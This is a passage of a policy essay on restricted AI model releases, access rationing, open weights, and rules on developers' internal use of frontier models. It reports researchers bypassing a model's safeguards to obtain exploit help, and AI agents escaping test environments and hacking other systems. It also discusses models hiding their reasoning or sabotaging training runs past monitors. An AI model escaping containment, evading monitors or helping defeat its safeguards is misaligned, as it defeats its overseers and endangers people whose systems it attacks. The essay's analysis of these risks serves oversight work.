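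The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations were also spending much more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

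AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in this part of the work came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

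UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly defended systems, but its tests had no active defences, such as staff responding to an intrusion. The results are therefore stronger evidence of danger to poorly defended networks than to well-defended ones.

Anthropic widened access in stages. On June 2, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project if they met its conditions. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation and send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In October it replaced the partner list with three access tiers that security professionals can apply for.

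### Protecting the public and protecting incumbents

The argument that restricting access protects the public rests on the time it takes to fix software. By late May, according to Anthropic, its partners were finding flaws faster than they could verify, report and repair them. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on April 7, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while defenders were still repairing them. A head start helps defenders a lot because they have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker may need only one that is still unrepaired.

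This case doesn't depend on Mythos being far better than every other model. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that the claims were exaggerated at 50 percent, but argued that society's response should depend on what the model can do, not on how it compares with competitors. If older models were already dangerous, people had been too relaxed about them. Anthropic's later behaviour also fits its stated reason. In April it said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and it did so two months later.

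Restricting access arguably protects incumbents. The partners included some of the largest companies in the world, and they got a powerful tool and free credits, while a small software company outside the programme had to defend its products with weaker models. Anthropic did donate $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers of open-source software apply for access. But it chose the partners and set the conditions itself, even though it wrote in April that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term.

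Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold back. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising for a company about to offer shares, and Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that some people saw the limited release as posturing before the share sale. Because chips were scarce, Anthropic also gave up less revenue than a company with idle hardware would have. The quick reversal raises doubts too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months.

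Fable 5's filters also support the critics' case. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they flag requests about distillation and about building cutting-edge AI, as well as subjects that are more obviously dangerous. Blocking distillation makes it harder for competitors to catch up. Anthropic defends the block by arguing that a competitor could release the copied abilities without safeguards, which is a real risk. The filter on AI development may also have a safety purpose, but it leaves Anthropic's own researchers free to use the model for the work that most helps a developer stay ahead.

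A restriction can serve both safety and commercial purposes, so a commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety reason was false. How the restriction changes over time is better evidence. If it exists for safety, it should loosen as safeguards improve or as similar abilities become available elsewhere, and it should not single out competitors. The limits on Mythos fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic gave its competitors Google and Microsoft access from the start, expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, and cut the price by more than half with Mythos 5. The filters on distillation and AI development fit less well, because they affect competitors most.

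One developer's restrictions on access also protect the public only while other developers restrict access too or have less capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices because of the cybersecurity risks of its Astra model. By October, Astra was available to the public and Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3.

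### General sale

When a developer sells access to the public, anyone who can pay gets the capability, including competitors and people in industries the developer knows nothing about. Chips remain scarce, so the developer still has to decide who gets how much access.

Price is one way to ration access. Suppose a programming job uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. It would cost $62.50 at Mythos Preview's price and $25 at Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company that gains $50 from the job would buy it only at the lower price. Rationing by price directs copies to profitable uses, but it also favours customers who have more money. A hospital and a hedge fund may be willing to pay very different amounts for the same hour of work, for reasons that have little to do with its value to society.

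Usage limits divide the supply more evenly. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for just under two weeks, then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity to include it again. When the model returned in July after an interruption, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. Under such a rule, everyone on the same plan gets the same allowance, whatever they want the model for. Developers combine these limits with pricing by letting customers who need more pay by the token.

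Access also depends on location. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies with majority owners there. Governments can impose much tighter limits. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that both models were subject to export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons.

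Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one.

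The US government restored access unevenly. In mid-June the White House would not let other G7 countries regain access to Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 26 the government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers worldwide regained access to that model the next day, while partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5. Access to an American developer's models therefore depends on both the company and the US government. An order against access by foreign nationals, read literally, could also cover a developer's own foreign employees, so even internal use isn't entirely under the developer's control.

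Suppliers can also cut access for one customer. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's planned purchase later fell through.

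OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor after SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, bought the programming tool for $60 billion. The purchase closed on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract, and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI.

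Cursor had 76 days to prepare, far longer than Windsurf had, and OpenAI said this was the maximum notice in the contract. But Cursor would get no new OpenAI models during that time. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that developers could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by connecting their own accounts, so OpenAI stopped Cursor only from offering the models as part of its product.

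OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, so the decision benefited it commercially whatever the reason. IDC says access to models has become a competitive instrument. The case resembles the foreclosure in Besanson's model, but OpenAI had supplied Cursor until Cursor changed owners, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to weaken a competitor. In both cases the customer lost access because of who owned it or was about to own it. A company that builds on someone else's model can reduce this risk by making its product work with several suppliers, though it may have to give up features that only one model supports.

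Suppliers also see what their customers do. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. It says it will use the data only for safety, not for training. The records help it spot attacks that spread across many requests, but a customer with confidential work has to trust the supplier or do without the model.

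### Open weights

A user who downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own chips avoids most of this dependence, because no supplier can raise the price, end the contract or inspect the requests. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 on June 12, anyone who had downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could keep working. Kimi was weaker overall, but Anthropic found in its own tests that it could identify the same vulnerabilities and build the same demonstration that had alarmed the government. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore still get the ability that the order took away from Anthropic's customers by downloading Kimi.

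The user is still partly dependent on others, because running the model takes chips and the developer can refuse to publish its next model. An old copy keeps working indefinitely but falls further behind the best models each month.

The same independence removes safeguards. Anyone with the weights can train a model further and weaken its refusals. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 are separate systems, so someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Nobody monitors accounts or bans users either. Developers also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and applied it to every user. A developer can add such a fix to a later version of an open model, but people can keep using the earlier one.

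Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It rates how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. With open weights, one person can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everybody, which makes the last three ratings all high. The danger then depends mostly on the first rating, how much the model adds to what attackers already have. Publishing an ordinary model may therefore do little harm, while publishing the first one with a dangerous new skill could do a great deal.

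Who has a given capability also changes quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, and an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. At that rate, a model seven months behind has about 30 percent of the leader's capability, but it will reach the leader's present level in seven months.

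Open weights also reduce the risk of a coup. A small group with its own copies has a much greater advantage if nobody else has a comparable model, and widely available models give opponents some means to detect and resist an attack. But open weights also give criminals the same models, and whoever controls the largest data centres can still run far more copies than anyone else. Selected access can spread capability among several independent institutions while keeping it from most criminals. How well that works depends on who picks the institutions and whether those institutions are independent of the developer.

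| Form of access | Who gains most | Who depends on whom | What someone can withdraw | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's leaders and staff | Outsiders depend on the developer's restraint | The developer can stop its own use | A small group gains power that outsiders cannot see or match |
| Selected partners | The chosen organisations and the developer | Partners depend on the developer and its government | Future use, but not work already done | The developer favours established companies, or excludes defenders who need help |
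| General sale | Customers who can pay and live in a permitted place | Customers depend on the supplier and its government | Future use, sometimes within hours | Customers lose a model they have built on, or attackers get past its safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone with chips, especially owners of large data centres | Users depend on chip suppliers, and on the developer for new versions | New versions, but not copies already downloaded | Attackers remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |

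## Rules for internal use and proposals to limit the gap

Many rules on AI take effect only when a developer releases a model. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One sells access, so under such a rule it has to test the model and publish a report on its risks. The other never sells access, but gives the model to its own researchers and lets it read the company's code and start training runs. The second company has no duties under the rule, though its model probably has fewer safeguards and more opportunity to do damage.

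*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to laws on ordinary products, which assume that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. Some industries are already regulated differently. Government inspectors work on site at US nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before starting a clinical trial.

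### How internal models escape oversight

Kwon and Casper examined the rules in California, New York and the EU as of January 2026, along with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. They found gaps in what the rules cover, when they apply and what regulators can find out.

A law can leave it unclear whether it covers internal use. Under the bill in Congress, a company that trained a very large model to automate its own research would arguably have to give officials its code and weights on request. But the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a company gives outsiders access. If the company ignored the request and used the model only internally, officials would have no way to enforce the request.

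Laws also tend to require checks at fixed times, while an internal model can change every day. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January. If the company judges each change to be minor, it never has to report any of them.

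Regulators may not know that a model exists. Under the bill in Congress, officials could demand a company's code, training data and weights, but only if they already knew that the company had a model worth asking about. A company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials noticing, unless an employee spoke up. Only a few well-known companies can afford to train a frontier model, so officials can guess whom to ask, but they are much less likely to know which unreleased models those companies have or how their staff use them.

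### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two state laws deal with internal use most directly, and their provisions on it are nearly identical. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only when the developer releases it. But large developers also have duties that apply to models they have not released.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It has to review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to use one "extensively internally". Every quarter it must send state officials a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. When it reports a critical safety incident, it has to say whether internal use was involved. The laws differ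 mainly in these respects:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for staff who report risks | For staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None |

Neither law defines "extensively". Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview for coding and data generation would almost certainly count, but a company could argue that a model twenty researchers tried for a week did not. The quarterly schedule is also slow compared with the pace of the industry. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, so a model's entire internal-only period can fall between two summaries.

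The summaries don't include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate. Officials can learn from New York's registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run.

### The EU's AI Act and its research exemption

The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which on Kwon and Casper's reading includes internal use in the EU. The Act is less clear about general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, because its article on scope mentions them only when they are placed on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, helps close this gap by treating a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This would cover most models that staff use for real work, because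 the company has connected them to its tools and data.

The Act's code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their obligations. Signatories have to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They also have to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools, but they decide which changes are material.

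The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the developer places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. Officials could argue that, under the recital, internal use already places the model on the market, so the company owes the detailed report too. Kwon and Casper note that key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

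A dispute over research may test how far the Act applies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission then asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such testing. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

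The Act has two provisions on research. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model built to study how deception arises. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up work on a commercial model shouldn't qualify, because the purpose is a product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The companies seem to have a better argument here, since they were running tests. But if a company's engineers were already using the model for their daily work, the company had arguably put it into service, and the exclusion would no longer apply.

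The answer matters because the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, but this restriction would have little effect on a developer that never planned to sell the model.

### The White House Accord

US federal policy on internal use is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month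 later.

These commitments apply to internal use indirectly. An auditor of a company's safety controls would have reason to look at the models its staff use, whether or not the public can use them. Dario Amodei also writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. But the commitments reported so far concern supervision. They don't limit how long a developer can keep a model to itself or what it can use the model for, and a company that broke them would not be breaking the law.

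### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his follow-up of November 30, outlines a possible US law, much of which would apply before a model is released.

Under this outline, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

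Amodei also proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to keep developers well short of what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the process.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. As an experiment, it won't use a model that advances the frontier to do research on improving AI until 14 days after training. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In February, staff waited only 24 hours to start using Mythos, during a review with a narrower purpose.

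The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Separately, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

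### How much time a wait buys

A wait doesn't stop research, because staff can carry on with the previous model. In the earlier example, a developer would need six months of unaided research for each new model. Its old model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and its new one makes it twice as fast. With no wait, the successor takes three months. With a two-month wait, staff use the old model for those two months and do work that would take three months unaided. They then do the remaining three months' worth with the new model in a month and a half. The successor takes 3.5 months in total, so the two-month wait delays it by only two weeks.

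In general, if a wait of w months ends before the successor is finished, the delay is

w × (1 − s_old/s_new),

where s_old and s_new are the speeds of research with each model. If the new model were three times as useful as the old one, instead of a third more useful, the same two-month wait would cost 1.3 months. A wait therefore has most effect when models are improving fastest, and the delays add up over several generations.

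The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The last column of the table comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
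|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The estimates are consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The first two columns are medians of wide ranges. Their figures for the longer wait are also based on the assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed. According to the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

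Critics found Anthropic's 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

The AI Futures Project is more favourable. It supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block internal use, though it expects disputed judgment calls. It calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but wants the legally required wait to be longer than 60 to 90 days. It mainly disagrees about how much time safety work needs. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American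 lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group would prefer to pause AI research now and try to negotiate such an agreement.

Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards inadequate. Amodei argues that a leading company can get its competitors to improve their safety practices by improving its own first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's race to stay ahead also makes other companies race. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law shouldn't stop states from passing stricter rules on frontier AI, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. That position would protect the California and New York laws, which contain the most explicit US rules on internal use.

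### Opposite effects on the gap

Delaying internal use of a new model narrows the gap between internal and public models, because it holds back the developer's researchers without changing the public's access. Pausing release also sounds cautious, but it widens the gap, because the researchers keep using the model while the public waits.

The time-horizon formula from the earlier section gives the size of each effect. Suppose a developer normally releases a model four months after training it, and horizons double every 3.6 months. The last column compares the best model the developer can use for AI research with the best public one.

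| Policy | Public gets the model after | Researchers can use it after | Horizon of research model divided by public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 months | At once | 2.2 |
| 14-day wait | 4 months | Half a month | 2.0 |
| 60-day wait | 4 months | 2 months | 1.5 |
| Three-month pause on release | 7 months | At once | 3.8 |
| Three-month pause and 14-day wait | 7 months | Half a month | 3.5 |

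Anthropic has adopted both measures. A 14-day wait narrows the gap by 14 days, so a pause that delays a release by longer than that widens the gap overall. The training delay postpones the next model for everyone and gives the public time to catch up if releases continue.

The table assumes that each policy does not change the pace of progress, and it counts only AI research. During a wait like Amodei's, a developer could still use its new model to build products, trade shares or look for flaws in other companies' software.

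### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports Amodei's wait but wants the public to have the model during it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. If a developer took four months to release a model, its researchers could use it to build the next one only after seven months. The ratio, as used in the table above, would be about 0.6, so the public would have a better model than the researchers building the next one.

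Brinton had already argued in November, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, that developers should use only publicly released models for internal research, with no added 90-day wait. Brinton thought that companies would still keep their revenue under this rule and that the United States would keep its lead over China.

Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for customers' tasks, such as making slides, that don't help its own research. Each new model could provoke a public or government backlash if it threatens more jobs. The company may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational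 Awareness estimates that about a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

He claims his rule would help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments, prevent an extreme concentration of power, and make companies race less.

Public release could plausibly help alignment because people would try the model in ways its developer had not thought of, and the developer could correct some of the faults they found before the model helped train another. But 90 days without trouble might not show that the model is safe for building its successor. AdamYedidia (2026) raised this doubt in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, despite being largely persuaded by Patel's essay. Customers can't give a model access to the developer's training systems, so public use wouldn't reveal how it behaves there.

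The rule would clearly help the public and governments see what AI can do. Legislators and outside researchers could try the models used to develop the next generation, instead of relying on leaks and company reports. But they would have only the public version, which might refuse many of the most revealing requests.

The effect on power is more limited. The rule would stop a developer from using a secret model to extend its lead in AI research, but not from using it for hacking or political strategy, the uses that matter most in a coup. It also might not make companies race less. Rumours about secret models would cause less alarm, because each company would know what the others were building with, but the 90 days would start only at release. A company that released a model a month earlier could begin its next one a month earlier, which would reward companies for cutting short their safety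 tests.

### Misuse, theft and distillation

One objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release, as many of Mills's sources believed. Patel replies that a model its developer can't control after release is even more dangerous when it is building the next model. He compares keeping it for research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. In his view, the problems a developer must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. For example, if monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging a training run.

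This argument is convincing when the danger comes from the model itself, but less so when it comes from the user. If a model hides its reasoning or breaks out of tests, keeping it from customers does nothing to protect the developer's own systems. But a model that is honest and follows instructions can still provide enough biological knowledge to help a terrorist. A company can vet and watch a few hundred researchers, while a public service has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying until they get past its filters, so a model that is safe enough for internal research may not be safe enough for public use.

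Patel reduces this problem by allowing a restricted public version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research as long as it also sold access to Fable, which has more safeguards. This makes the rule more practical, but it leaves open how similar the two versions must be. A developer could release a version so heavily filtered that the public learned almost nothing about the model used inside the company.

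Selling access doesn't hand over the weights, but it can make them easier to steal, since a developer may have to run the model in more data centres and with outside cloud companies. Under Patel's rule, the developer would take this risk at least 90 days before it got any research benefit from the model. But keeping a model internal doesn't make it secure. Kwon and Casper point out that the best internal models are valuable targets for foreign governments, while competition discourages companies from spending time and money on security.

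Distillation is a more serious difficulty. Rivals would have three months to collect a model's answers before its developer could use it to build another. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it. But a rival could still train its own model on ordinary programming answers and then use that model for research. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so rivals abroad might have a similar model by the time the developer could use its own for research, and no law would stop them from using it immediately. The developer would usually still have more chips, but it would have lost much of its lead in model quality.

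An ordinary waiting period, without public release, shares part of this drawback because foreign rivals could ignore it. But it wouldn't give them the model's answers to copy.

### What an inspector could check

Every rule on internal use depends on someone finding out what happens inside the company. The AI Futures Project also wants to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Besanson, whose model of foreclosure appeared earlier, proposes that a supplier give rivals the same quality of service it gives its own products.

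| Rule | What an inspector could observe | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Whether reports arrive on time and agree with one another | Describe risks vaguely, or call each change too small to report |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and how staff use them | Keep evaluators away from some projects, or restrict what they publish |
| Wait before research use | Records of which model ran each internal job | Label research as safety work, or use a model the rule doesn't cover |
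| Public release for 90 days first | The release date, which anyone can confirm, and the same internal records | Release a much weaker version under the same name |
| Cap on research computing | Chip hours spent on each kind of work | Classify research as something else, or have another company do it |
| Equal service to rivals | Speed, errors and usage limits for matching requests | Keep the best model out of the service that rivals can buy |

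Outside evaluators working inside the company could help enforce most of the other rules, because they could compare the company's reports with what its staff were doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access in September, and Amodei says they have since begun work. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot from inside a company but may be able to tell the public little of it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study. Evaluators would be more independent if the law guaranteed their access and let them report everything to a regulator in confidence. Confidential reporting would protect the company's trade secrets without letting it hide problems.

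Records of computing use would make a wait or a cap easier to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip hours, purpose, user and model for every job, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In the blog version, they roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. That is far longer than the delays estimated for a 60-day wait, but this estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project.

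Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs wouldn't stop a determined cheat. With stronger checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive them. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing, an error that size would be tolerable for a cap. But it could hide a serious breach of a waiting period, because a small share of a large developer's chips can do the work of many thousands of people.

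A compute cap also lets researchers use the best model from its first day, but with fewer copies. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap is about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would prefer both. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect once AI has automated most of it.

California legislators have since proposed this combination. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would cap the share of computing that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research, though they could sell it, test it and use it for safety work in the meantime. Both rules would start in April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

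Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but *Analyzing SB 27* describes several ways around it. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and better methods may soon produce smaller models that beat the older, larger ones companies could use during the wait. A developer could also sell its new model to a start-up, let the start-up do the research and then obtain the results. Independent checks of companies' computing figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

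SB 27 measures the wait from the last change to a model's weights, so a developer cannot release a model, train it much further and treat it as the same one. Patel's rule would need a similar provision. But if every change restarted the 90 days, a developer that corrected a fault in its model would have to wait again before using it for research, so it might leave the fault uncorrected.

Equal service is the easiest rule to test from outside. An inspector could send the same requests through a rival's account and through the developer's own product, then compare the speed and the number of failures. The developer could blame a difference on a shortage of chips, so the inspector would also need to see how it divides them. But a rule that covers only the models a developer sells would not affect those it keeps for itself. If the rule also covered the developer's best model, competitors would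 get that model as soon as the developer's own products did, and the developer would need an exception for models that are dangerous to share. Someone would then have to judge whether the developer was withholding a model because of the danger or to keep an advantage over its rivals.
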